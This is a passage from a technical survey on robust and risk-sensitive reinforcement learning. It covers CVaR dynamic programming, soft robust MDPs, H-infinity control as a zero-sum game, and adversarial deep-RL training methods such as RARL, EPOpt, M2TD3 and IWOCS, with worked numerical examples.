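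The CVaR of the total return also has a worst-case form, but the adversary now changes the probabilities of whole runs. Let P be the known model and P′ the adversary's. On every possible run, the ratios of their transition probabilities must satisfy

∏ P′(next state | history) / P(next state | state, action) ≤ 1/λ.

At λ = 0.5, the adversary can make a zero certain on the first play by doubling its probability. This uses up the whole allowance, so the second coin must stay fair and the expected total is 5. The uncertainty set isn't rectangular, because a change at one step limits later changes, and the transition probabilities may depend on the whole history.

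### A dynamic program that can fail

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed adding the remaining allowance to the state, which the agent tracks as a risk level that starts at λ. When the adversary multiplies the probability of the next state by some factor, the agent multiplies the risk level by the same factor. Value iteration then runs over all pairs of states and risk levels. Many later algorithms used this method, and it has been applied to motion planning for automated vehicles.

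*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that the method can return suboptimal policies, no matter how finely it divides the risk levels. In the paper's counterexample, λ is 0.5 and a fair coin puts the agent in one of two states. In one state, it receives 10. In the other, it chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 otherwise.

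If the agent plays safe, the worst half of the outcomes is all zeros, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half contains outcomes of −50 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3, so the CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The best achievable value is 0, but the dynamic program computes 4.

The error comes from the order of the choices. Under CVaR, the agent fixes its policy before the adversary responds. The adversary would give the state with the choice a probability of 1 against the safe policy and 0.4 against the gamble. In the dynamic program, the adversary sets this probability first, and the agent then picks the better action. The adversary's best choice is 0.6, which gives both actions a value of 4. Since the actions are tied, the program can return the gamble, whose true CVaR is −14.

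When the policy is fixed, the order doesn't matter and the recursion is correct. Hau and colleagues also show that a similar method works for value at risk, the return that a policy falls below with probability at most λ. That recursion has a maximum over risk levels instead of a minimum, and two maxima can be taken in either order.

Godbout and Durand (2025) prove in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the program never underestimates a policy's CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also construct an MDP in which no single policy based on the state and risk level is optimal for every initial λ. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk aversion.

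An older method avoids the error by using another formula for CVaR:

CVaR(X) = max over z of (z − E[max(z − X, 0)]/λ).

For a fixed threshold z, the agent only has to minimize its expected shortfall below z. The designer includes the difference between z and the rewards so far in the state, solves the resulting ordinary MDP, and repeats this for different thresholds. In the counterexample with z = 10, the expected shortfall is 5 for the safe action and 12 for the gamble. The agent therefore chooses the safe action, and the formula gives the correct value, 10 − 5/0.5 = 0.

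*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this method and notes that the agent never needs to randomize once the state includes the remaining shortfall. The drawback is that the shortfall is continuous and can have a very wide range, whereas risk levels lie between 0 and 1.

### Penalties instead of fixed sets

In a soft robust MDP, the adversary may choose any transition model but incurs a penalty D for moving away from the nominal one. The Bellman equation is

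v(s) = max over a of min over p of (r(s, a) + γ · (Σ p(s′) v(s′) + D(p, P(· | s, a)))).

If the penalty D is zero inside an uncertainty set and infinite outside it, the soft robust MDP is an ordinary robust MDP. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, prove that for every convex risk measure applied step by step, some penalty gives a soft robust MDP with the same values. With rewards instead of costs, convex risk measures are those that meet all the conditions for coherence except possibly the third. The penalty for the entropic risk measure is the KL divergence divided by β. For linear systems with quadratic costs, the same link between risk aversion and robustness leads to H-infinity control.

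In the worked update with β = 0.1, the adversary changes the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20. This lowers the expected next value from 7.5 to 6.20, but the penalty adds 0.68, for a total of 6.88. The backup is 1 + 0.9 × 6.88 = 7.19, so the agent prefers the alternative worth 7.3.

With a soft penalty, the designer does not need to draw a sharp boundary around the plausible models, but must still choose β. Zhang and colleagues also prove that exact policy gradients converge to the best policy in these problems. Their result depends on applying the risk measure only to the next state, not to the agent's random choice of action. Under the classical definition, which covers both, the uncertainty set depends on the policy and gradient methods can get stuck.

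Many algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset subtract a penalty from the reward wherever their learned models disagree. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a form of soft robustness and illustrates its drawback with two slot machines. The dataset covers only one machine, which pays 1 with probability 0.5. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays that machine, even if the other one is much better.

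The proposed alternative is a Bayesian agent that maximizes its average return over the plausible models and remembers what it observes. Over 100 plays, it briefly tries the unknown machine and then settles on the better one. It earns slightly less than the penalized agent if the unknown machine is worse and clearly more if it is better. On 33 benchmark datasets, a deep-learning version performed about as well as leading methods that use penalties, and it achieved the best reported results on seven.

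### CVaR across environments

A designer who has a probability for each environment can apply CVaR to the expected returns J(π, θ). In the yard example, the probabilities are 0.90 for normal ground, 0.08 for slippery ground and 0.02 for the hopeless task.

| λ | Fast | Careful | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Wait |
| 0.05 | 0 | 3.60 | 1 | Careful |
| 0.10 | 0 | 4.80 | 1 | Careful |
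| 0.50 | 8.00 | 6.56 | 1 | Fast |
| 1.00 | 9.00 | 6.78 | 1 | Fast |

As λ rises, the choice changes from Wait to Careful at λ = 0.024 and from Careful to Fast at λ = 0.26. At λ = 0.05, the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 20, which raises the probability of the hopeless task to 0.4 and leaves 0.6 for slippery ground. Careful then earns 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 and Fast earns nothing. At λ = 0.02 or below, the adversary can make the hopeless task certain, so the result is the same as under the worst-case rule.

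CVaR can also select policies that no average would, because it uses the worst permitted weights for each policy, whereas an average fixes the weights before the agent chooses a policy. In the example from Dennis and colleagues, one such policy always earns 75. Each alternative earns 0 in one of the five environments and 100 in the rest, so with equal probabilities its CVaR is 100 − 20/λ for λ of at least 0.2 and 0 below that. The policy that always earns 75 is therefore the best choice for every λ below 0.8.

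Unlike the worst-case rule, CVaR needs a probability for each environment, and for small λ the result depends mostly on the rarest ones. At λ = 0.03, Careful has a CVaR of 2 and beats Wait. If the probability of the hopeless task were 0.03 instead of 0.02, Careful's CVaR would be 0 and the robot would wait. A designer who samples 100 environments has a 13% chance of missing the hopeless one. EPOpt, which trains deep agents on the worst fraction of sampled environments, has the same problem.

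Since J is already an expected return, this CVaR does not account for chance within each environment. Rigter instead takes the CVaR of the actual return under a belief about the models, which covers both chance and ignorance about the model. Under this measure, however, if the fixed machine is equally likely to pay 0 or 10, one play on it has the same value as one play on the coin machine.

Han, He and Liu (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, separate risk aversion from robustness to a wrong model by using an inner risk measure for chance and an outer one for the unknown model. They give the example of a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know the income distribution. A single CVaR at 0.05 measures the average income of the poorest 5% in a population averaged over all the plausible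 distributions. Adding an outer CVaR at 0.5 means calculating the average income of the poorest 5% under each distribution, then averaging the results over the worst half of the distributions.

### Percentiles over models

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, use a percentile instead of an average of the worst cases. The agent maximizes the return y that its policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − ε over the possible models:

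max over π and y of y, subject to Pr(J(π, θ) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε.

In the yard with ε = 0.05, Careful guarantees 6, Wait guarantees 1 and Fast guarantees 0. At ε = 0.10, Fast guarantees 10 and becomes the best choice, whereas it doesn't have the best CVaR until λ reaches 0.26. A percentile doesn't depend on how bad the excluded cases are. If running on slippery ground wrecked the robot and gave a return of −1,000, Fast would still guarantee 10 at ε = 0.10, but its CVaR at λ = 0.5 would fall from 8 to −152.

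Finding the best policy for a percentile is NP-hard in general. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an exception found by Delage and Mannor. If the transition probabilities are known and the uncertainty about rewards is Gaussian, the problem becomes a standard type of convex optimization. Otherwise, designers usually settle for the lower bound from a robust MDP, which Lobo and colleagues showed is often loose.

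*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) explains why robust MDPs are much easier to solve than these alternatives. It treats the transition model as random and considers risk measures that depend only on the distribution of expected returns and never assign a lower value to a higher return. If the model stays fixed during the run, then in general only the worst case and best case satisfy a Bellman equation on the original states. If nature draws a new model at every step, the mean does too.

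The proof shows that a suitable risk measure must be additive for independent quantities. CVaR is not additive in this sense, since at λ = 0.5 each play on the coin machine is worth 0 but two plays together are worth 5.

When the model is unknown but fixed, even the mean of the expected returns over the possible models can fail to satisfy the Bellman equation. In an example from the paper, a process earns 1 per step and continues with an unknown probability, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With γ = 1/2, its expected return averaged over the possible models is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. Putting this value into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives about 1.35. The values differ because the equation uses a continuation probability of 1/2 at every step, although a process that has already continued once is more likely to have a high probability of continuing again.

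## H-infinity control as a forerunner

Engineers developed H-infinity control in the 1980s, about two decades before robust MDPs took their modern form. Its users design a controller as if an adversary were disturbing the system, and researchers later applied this game between controller and adversary to reinforcement learning.

Control engineers minimize a cost instead of maximizing a return, and their states and actions are usually continuous, such as positions and forces. In the 1960s, much of their research concerned linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which assumes linear dynamics, Gaussian noise, and a cost that is quadratic in the state and the control. Under these assumptions, the controller with the lowest average cost uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from noisy measurements, then multiplies the estimate by a fixed gain to obtain the control.

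### Optimal controllers with no safety margin

If the controller can observe the exact state, the optimal gain comes with a safety margin. In continuous time, the system stays stable even if the actuator loses nearly half its strength. It was an open question whether a complete LQG controller, which estimates the state with a Kalman filter, has any such guarantee until Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that it has none.

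Doyle's counterexample is an unstable system with two state variables. The controller assumes that a command of 1 produces a force of 1, but the real force is m. The system becomes unstable if

m > 1 + 1/(fd),

where f = 2 + √(4 + q) is the feedback gain and d = 2 + √(4 + σ) is the filter gain. Here q is the weight on state errors in the cost, and σ is the intensity of the noise. If both are 1, an actuator 6% stronger than assumed makes the system unstable. If both are 10,000, an error of 0.01% is enough, although the controller is still optimal for its model.

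Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, questioned the LQG objective because it requires the designer to know the statistics of the disturbance. In many practical problems, the disturbance could be any member of a set. In audio equipment, for example, it may be a narrow-band signal anywhere between 20 Hz and 20 kHz, rather than noise spread over that whole range. Zames therefore proposed minimizing the largest amplification of any disturbance. He also treated the system as one of many possible systems around a nominal one, and this set of systems is much like the uncertainty set of a robust MDP.

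### The H-infinity norm as a game

The energy of a signal is the sum of its squares over time. Suppose the system starts at rest, so that only the disturbance w can move it, and the designer wants to keep both the state x and the control u small. The H-infinity norm of the controlled system is then

max over w of √(Σ (x² + u²) / Σ w²),

taken over all disturbances with finite, non-zero energy. Its square is the largest ratio of output energy to disturbance energy. Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, explains that for a linear system this norm equals the peak of the frequency response. The worst disturbance is therefore a sine wave at the frequency that the system amplifies most. The name comes from a space of functions that the mathematician Hardy introduced, and Kwakernaak calls it "somewhat unfortunate".

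If the norm is at most g, then Σ (x² + u² − g²w²) is at most zero for every disturbance. The design problem therefore becomes a zero-sum game in which the controller minimizes this sum and an adversary chooses the disturbance to maximize it. The adversary can use unlimited energy, but each unit subtracts g² from the sum, similar to the penalty on the adversary in a soft robust MDP. Lowering the attenuation level g reduces this penalty and makes the controller's task harder.

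Take a system with one state variable and the dynamics x′ = x + u + w, where x′ is the state at the next step. Suppose the value of the game from state x is cx². The Bellman equation is then

cx² = min over u of max over w of (x² + u² − g²w² + c(x + u + w)²).

If c is less than g², the adversary's best disturbance is w = c(x + u)/(g² − c). The controller's best choice is u = −Kx, where K = c − 1. Substituting both into the equation gives

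K(K + 1) = g²/(g² − 1).

This is the scalar form of the game's Riccati equation. Without an adversary, g is infinite, the right-hand side is 1, and the feedback gain K is 0.618. At g = 2, the gain rises to 0.758, and the adversary pushes the state away from zero with a force of 0.19x.

The limit is g = √2, where K = 1 and c = g² = 2. The terms in w² then cancel, and the last two terms of the equation reduce to 2(x + u)² + 4(x + u)w. The adversary can make this arbitrarily large unless u = −x, so the controller must use a gain of 1. Below √2, the adversary can raise the cost without limit, so no controller that acts before seeing the current disturbance can meet the bound.

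We can check the limiting case by setting u = −x, which makes the dynamics x′ = w. Each disturbance w then becomes the next state, and the control applied at that state is −w. Together they add 2w² to the output energy, so the ratio of output energy to disturbance energy is exactly 2 for every disturbance.

With a smaller gain, the worst disturbance is constant and long-lasting. A constant disturbance w moves the state to w/K. Each step there adds (1 + K²)w²/K² to the output energy, so the ratio of output energy to disturbance energy approaches 1 + 1/K². The table compares this worst case with the average cost under independent random noise of variance 1.

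| Attenuation level g | Gain K | Average cost per step under random noise | Largest energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.618 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 2 | 0.758 | 1.67 | 2.74 |
| √2 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The gain of 1 protects best against the worst disturbance, but if the noise is random, its control cost is 24% higher than that of the gain of 0.618. Setting g = 2 gives most of the protection and raises the control cost by only 3%.

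Systems with many state variables need a matrix in place of c, but the equilibrium strategies of both players are still linear in the state (*Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Early solution methods for H-infinity problems required several Riccati equations of increasing size. *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle et al., 1989) reduced these to two equations, or one if the controller observes the full state. The equations determine whether a suitable controller exists for a given g, so a designer can try different values to search for the lowest feasible one.

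### From disturbances to wrong models

Suppose the designer assumes x′ = x + u, but the real system follows x′ = (1 + δ)x + u. The missing term acts as a disturbance w = δx. Unlike outside noise, this disturbance depends on the state, so a larger state produces a larger disturbance, which may increase the state further.

The small-gain theorem gives a condition that rules this out. Suppose the controller keeps the output energy below g² times the disturbance energy, and the model error turns at most a fraction h² of the output energy into new disturbance energy. One trip around this loop then multiplies the energy by at most g²h². If gh is less than 1, the effects die out and the system is stable.

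In the example, a controller with gain K keeps the energy of the state below 1/K² times that of the disturbance, for K up to 1. The model error produces a disturbance with δ² times the energy of the state, so the system is stable if |δ| < K. It therefore remains stable for errors below 0.618 in either direction with a gain of 0.618, and below 1 with a gain of 1. Because the argument uses only energies, the error may also change from step to step within these limits.

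The condition can be too strict because it ignores the direction of the error. If δ = −1, the real system is x′ = u, and a gain of 0.618 gives x′ = −0.618x, which is stable even though the error exceeds the limit. Kwakernaak describes the same problem for errors in a single physical parameter. A bound large enough to cover these errors may also cover many that can't occur, so the condition can rule out a controller that would work.

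Kwakernaak also warns against maximizing robustness alone. If a system is stable under every possible model error, a controller that does nothing, like the yard robot that always waits, has perfect stability robustness but does not reduce disturbances.

### An equivalent exponential cost

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, credit Jacobson with another objective for linear systems, proposed in 1973. It is the limit, over an ever longer run of T steps, of

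(1/T) · (2/β) · ln E[exp((β/2) · Σ (x² + u²))].

This is the entropic risk measure applied to the total cost and divided by the number of steps. For small β, it is approximately the average cost per step plus β/4 times the variance of the total cost per step. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, the controller that minimizes it also solves the game with g² = 1/β. At β = 1/4, for example, both problems give a gain of 0.758.

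The Gaussian distribution explains why the two problems also have the same limit. The probability density of a noise sequence falls in proportion to exp(−Σw²/2). If the output energy can reach ρ times the disturbance energy, the exponential cost of the worst sequences grows like exp(βρ Σw²/2). The objective is finite only if βρ < 1, so the largest energy ratio must be below g². The gain of 0.618 has a ratio of 3.62, so its cost is infinite for any β above 0.28. For the gain of 1, the limit on β is 0.5.

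### Learning the game

*Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya, conference paper 2000, journal article 2005) brought this game into reinforcement learning. In its method, an actor chooses the control, a disturber chooses the disturbance, and a critic estimates the value of each state. The reward includes an added g²w², so the disturber gains only if its disturbance lowers the rest of the reward by more than that amount. The actor and disturber both add random noise to their outputs. When the result is better than the critic predicted, the actor moves toward the variation it just tried, and the disturber moves away from its own.

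The first test was to balance a pendulum near its upright position, where the dynamics are almost linear. Learning started from a controller that already kept the pendulum stable. At g = 2, the learned values converged to the solution of the Riccati equation, and the learned gains came close to the gains derived from that solution.

In the second test, the controller had to swing a pendulum up from below and hold it upright. Morimoto and Doya trained a robust controller and a standard one on a pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. Both succeeded, and the standard controller needed fewer swings. When the mass was 3 kg and the friction coefficient 0.3, only the robust controller succeeded. The heavier pendulum moves like the original one under a disturbance that cancels two thirds of the motor's torque and adds some friction, so this model error has the same form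 as the disturbances in the game.

In his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Decomposition and Min-max Strategy for Fast and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto varied the attenuation level and measured the heaviest pendulum that each controller could swing up and balance. All the controllers had trained on a 1 kg pendulum.

| Attenuation level g | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | No adversary |
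|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest pendulum (kg) | 2.50 | 2.18 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.76 | 1.70 |

The steady trend is better evidence than the single comparison at 3 kg, because it shows that robustness increases as the penalty on the adversary's disturbances falls. Morimoto and Doya note that if g is too small, the method can't find a suitable policy, as in the linear game below √2.

Morimoto also trained a simulated robot with two joints to stand up. Under the training conditions, the standard controller succeeded in 27 of 100 attempts and the robust one in 17. When he increased the friction at the hip sixfold, the standard controller succeeded 11 times, while the robust one still succeeded 17 times. The robust controller had the better worst case, but the standard one had the higher average over the two conditions, 19 against 17. With 100 attempts per condition, these differences could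 be partly due to chance.

### What did not carry over

H-infinity control represents a model error as a signal added to the dynamics, while a robust MDP represents it as a set of transition probabilities. H-infinity control therefore needs states and disturbances with a meaningful size. The yard robot's locked gate can't naturally be described as a push of a certain energy, but a designer can easily include it in an uncertainty set. The guarantees also differ. An H-infinity bound covers disturbances of any finite energy, since the permitted output energy grows with the disturbance, but it doesn't give a minimum expected return or limit the probability of a fall.

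The mathematical guarantees also depend on linear dynamics. In the linear game, a Riccati equation gives the exact worst disturbance, and learning methods can be designed to approximate that solution. Sun and Jia (2024), in *Robust policy iteration for continuous-time stochastic H∞ control problem with unknown dynamics*, prove that their algorithm gets close to the equilibrium without a model if the error in each iteration is small enough. *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games* (2026) develops a method that learns the two players' gains without a separate critic, also for linear systems.

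Even there, policy gradients need care. In ordinary linear-quadratic control, the cost grows without limit as the controller approaches instability, so small steps that reduce the cost can't cross that boundary. Zhang, Hu and Başar show that an H-infinity constraint removes this protection, because the cost can stay finite right up to the constraint's boundary. In the scalar example with g = 2, the exponential cost is 2.32 at the best gain and only 3.44 at a gain of 0.577, but just below that gain it is infinite. They prove that two gradient methods stay within the constraint and converge to the best controller, while an ordinary gradient step has no such guarantee.

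For nonlinear systems, the Riccati equation becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which has no general analytical solution. Morimoto and Doya approximated its solution by learning but, as Zhang, Hu and Başar point out, gave no theoretical analysis of their algorithms. A learned disturber may fail to find the worst disturbance, so good performance against that disturber doesn't establish an H-infinity bound. For the same reason, good performance against a learned adversary doesn't establish a worst-case bound for a neural policy trained adversarially.

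*H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a method that learns a Lyapunov function together with the policy. Such a function proves stability if its value decreases along every path of the system. On a simulated cart with a pole to balance, the trained agent recovered from pushes four to six times as strong as its own maximum force, while the other methods nearly always failed. The experiment shows robustness to those pushes, but an H-infinity guarantee would have to cover every disturbance with finite energy.

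## Worst-case training of deep agents

Robust value iteration visits every state and, for every action, searches for the worst distribution over next states. This is impossible even for simple simulated robots. The half-cheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged robot that researchers often use as a test, has 17 state variables. Dividing each into ten ranges gives 10¹⁷ states, and each search would cover distributions over all of them.

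Deep reinforcement learning normally avoids this problem by sampling. The agent observes one next state at a time, and averaging over many samples approximates the expected value in the Bellman equation. But as with Q-learning, the samples come from the simulator's model rather than the worst-case one.

Researchers have therefore replaced the exact minimum with a learned opponent, a selection of bad runs, a search over a few physical parameters, or a penalty. These methods optimize different objectives, and none guarantees a worst-case return for a neural network. Most of the experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

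### An opponent that applies forces

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, extended Morimoto and Doya's actor and disturber to deep networks. In their method, RARL, an adversary observes the same state as the agent and applies forces to chosen points on the robot, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. Its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Training repeats two phases:

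1. Hold the adversary fixed and improve the agent with TRPO, an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm.
2. Hold the agent fixed and improve the adversary with the same algorithm.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task with RARL and compared them with policies trained by TRPO without an adversary. RARL's average return was higher on all four of the harder tasks, even when nothing disturbed the robot. The best policies from each method differed less. RARL's best had a return of 5,444 against TRPO's 5,093 on the half-cheetah, and 5,854 against 5,418 on a two-legged walker, but its return was slightly lower than TRPO's on the hopper and a swimming robot. On those two tasks, RARL's higher average must have come from fewer poor runs. RARL's policies also performed better when tested with a different robot mass or ground friction.

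These tests didn't include domain randomization. In *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019) criticized the field for rarely comparing robust methods with each other, since it is easy to outperform an algorithm that was not designed to be robust.

RARL optimizes the return against the most harmful forces its adversary has learned to apply, within a size limit. The forces, and therefore the dynamics, can change at every step. Pinto and colleagues compare raising the force limit to lowering the fraction λ in CVaR, but the comparison is only an analogy because RARL has no probability distribution over forces. They also warn that very strong forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from succeeding.

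### An opponent that alters actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the agent's actions, so the designer only has to choose one number, α. In their probabilistic version, the adversary replaces the agent's action with probability α. In their noisy version, the agent always carries out the mixture (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the action it chose and ā is the adversary's.

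Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there. In the probabilistic version, the two players never act at the same time, so the Bellman equation is

v(s) = (1 − α) · max over a of Q(s, a) + α · min over a of Q(s, a).

The agent still chooses the action with the highest value, but it learns to avoid states where a wrong action would greatly reduce its return. Suppose the best and worst actions are worth 10 and −20 beside a cliff, and 8 and 6 on a safer path. With a weight of α = 0.1 on the worst action, the position beside the cliff is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and the path is worth 7.8.

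Tessler and colleagues prove that this version is a robust MDP with a convex, rectangular uncertainty set, and that the agent never needs to randomize. In the noisy version, the agent may need to randomize. Suppose actions lie between −1 and 1, α is 1/2, and the reward is the square of the executed action. If the agent always picks the same a, the adversary picks ā = −a and the reward is 0. If the agent instead picks −1 or 1 with equal probability, it guarantees an expected reward of at least 1/4.

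Tessler and colleagues modified DDPG, which trains a critic network to estimate Q and an actor network to choose actions with high estimated Q. They tuned the settings on the hopper and tested the policies with robot masses that had not occurred in training. Both versions did better than ordinary DDPG on most MuJoCo tasks, even without disturbances.

The probabilistic version failed on the inverted pendulum, where the agent must balance a pole on a cart, and did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings from the hopper may not have suited this task, or that an adversary with α = 0.1 was strong enough to make balancing impossible.

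### Training on the worst runs

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) draws 240 simulators with different physical parameters and runs the current policy once in each, without an opponent. It then uses only the worst fraction ε of the runs for a TRPO update.

The aim is to maximize the CVaR of the expected return across simulators. But with only one run per simulator, the algorithm can't distinguish a difficult simulator from bad luck, so it instead optimizes the CVaR of the actual return, which varies with both the simulator and the randomness within each run.

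The main experiment varied the hopper's mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The table shows returns across a grid of these parameters.

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All runs (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst half (ε = 0.5) | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| Worst tenth (ε = 0.1) | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
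| Worst twentieth (ε = 0.05) | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Training on all runs, which is domain randomization, accounts for most of the improvement in the mean. Training on only the worst tenth of runs then doubled the 10th percentile but lowered the mean by 5%. The 5th percentile rose much less, so a small share of runs still went badly.

Using a small ε from the start made learning unstable. A policy gradient needs some good runs to reinforce, and early in training the worst tenth contains few of them. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained on all runs for the first 100 updates and only on the worst fraction for the next 100.

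### Searching for the worst parameters

If a simulator has adjustable physical parameters, an algorithm can search for the worst values directly. Abdullah and colleagues first tried searching over neural networks that predicted the next state, but the worst cases made no physical sense. In a pole-balancing task, for example, the pole's angle changed without any change in its angular velocity. They therefore searched over the simulator's parameters instead, within a Wasserstein ball around a reference setting.

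*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M2TD3, which also searches over these parameters and keeps them fixed within each episode. M2TD3 builds on TD3, a more stable successor to DDPG, and gives the critic the environment parameter θ as an extra input so that it can estimate how a change in θ would affect the return. At each update, the algorithm adjusts the actor to raise the estimated return and adjusts θ to lower it.

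This kind of search can get stuck at a value of θ that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidate values and trains the actor against the worst of them. When a candidate comes too close to another or is rarely the worst, M2TD3 replaces it with a random value. On the inverted pendulum with an uncertain pole mass, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

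Tanabe and colleagues tested methods on 19 tasks with one to three uncertain parameters. They trained each method ten times and estimated its worst-case return as the lowest average return on a grid of parameter values. The table shows five of the tasks. M2-DDPG is their method with DDPG in place of TD3. It is the fairer comparison for their version of RARL, which also uses DDPG.

| Worst-case return | M2TD3 | Domain randomization (TD3) | M2-DDPG | RARL (DDPG) |
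|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 | 4,130 | 1,640 | 950 | −1,770 |
| Hopper 1 | 621 | 528 | 538 | 332 |
| Inverted pendulum 1 | 822 | 318 | 649 | 153 |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | 5,270 | 6,760 | 4,510 | −520 |
| Small Hopper 1 | 2,880 | 3,420 | 1,400 | 510 |

M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than domain randomization on 13 of the 19 tasks, but domain randomization had a higher average return on 13. Replacing TD3 with DDPG often lowered performance by more than the difference between worst-case and average training, so comparisons between methods built on different algorithms can be misleading.

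On the other six tasks, domain randomization had the higher worst-case return, although some differences were small. An exact solution to the worst-case problem would have a worst-case return at least as high as domain randomization's, because the domain randomization policy is among the policies being optimized over. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that the worst-case objective is harder to optimize reliably than an average.

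The paper also tested M3DDPG, which lets the parameters change at every step, and it usually scored below M2-DDPG. On the Ant 1 task, for example, its worst-case return was 490, compared with 1,280 for M2-DDPG. The paper attributes this to M3DDPG training against a stronger adversary than necessary, since the parameters were fixed during the test.

### A sequence of ordinary problems

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, avoided training two players at once. Their method, IWOCS, works as follows:

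1. Train an ordinary agent in one environment and add its value function Q to a list.
2. In each state, rate every action by its lowest value on the list, and choose the action with the highest rating.
3. Search for the environment in which this combined policy earns the least.
4. If it earns as much there as its rating predicts, stop. Otherwise, train a new ordinary agent in that environment and repeat.

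The ratings can only fall as the list grows, so they converge, but not necessarily to the robust value. The earlier example in which p is either 0 or 1 shows what can go wrong. Each action is worth 4.74 in one model and 3.84 in the other. The lower value is still this high because the value function assumes that the agent chooses correctly after one mistake. Both actions get a rating of 3.84, but always taking the same action has a worst-case return of 0. The search then finds a model that is already on the list, so the method makes no further progress.

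That set isn't state-action rectangular, although the theory behind IWOCS requires it to be. Zouitine and colleagues note that the finite set of environments on the list and the MuJoCo tasks aren't rectangular either.

The deep version trains agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a reward for random actions. It uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for the worst environment. When the agent encounters states unlike those used to train any of the listed value functions, it falls back on a policy trained with domain randomization.

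Zouitine and colleagues compared IWOCS with the results that Tanabe and colleagues had reported for 11 of their tasks. They scaled worst-case returns so that ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. On this scale, IWOCS averaged 1.88, domain randomization 0.70 and RARL about 0. Much of the IWOCS average comes from the two hopper tasks, where it scored 6.34 and 4.64. Without them, its average is 1.08. IWOCS scored −0.27, worse than ordinary TD3, on one task with a four-legged robot called the ant. Zouitine and colleagues suspect that the worst environments for that task, with almost no mass or friction, made the robot's motion too chaotic to learn from.

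### A penalty in place of the minimum

For some uncertainty sets, the inner minimum has a simple formula that depends only on the nominal model. One such set is the L1 ball of radius ρ around the nominal distribution p̂. We write v for the values of the next states.

As explained earlier, the most harmful change takes ρ/2 from the state with the highest value and gives it to the state with the lowest. Hence

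min over p of Σ p(s′) v(s′) = Σ p̂(s′) v(s′) − (ρ/2) · (max v − min v).

In the worked update from the section on rectangularity, the values are 10, 5 and 0 and the radius is 0.2. The penalty is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which lowers the expected next value from 7.5 to 6.5, as before.

The formula holds whenever the best state has a nominal probability of at least ρ/2. Keeping the whole ball inside the simplex, the set of valid probability distributions, requires every state to meet this condition. With a radius of 1.6, the formula would give −0.5, which is lower than the value of any next state. The adversary can take only 0.6 of probability from the best state and 0.2 from the middle one, which leaves an expected value of 0.5. Derman and coauthors' fast method, described earlier, also ignores the constraint that probabilities cannot be negative.

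The formula also shows that an L1 set doesn't always change the policy. Suppose that rewards depend only on the current state and action, the radius is the same everywhere, and the ball around every nominal distribution stays inside the simplex. The penalty is then the same for every action in every state, so all robust values are lower than the ordinary values by γρ(max v − min v)/(2(1 − γ)), and the best actions stay the same. To get a different policy, the designer needs radii that vary between actions or a nominal model in which some transitions are rare or impossible.

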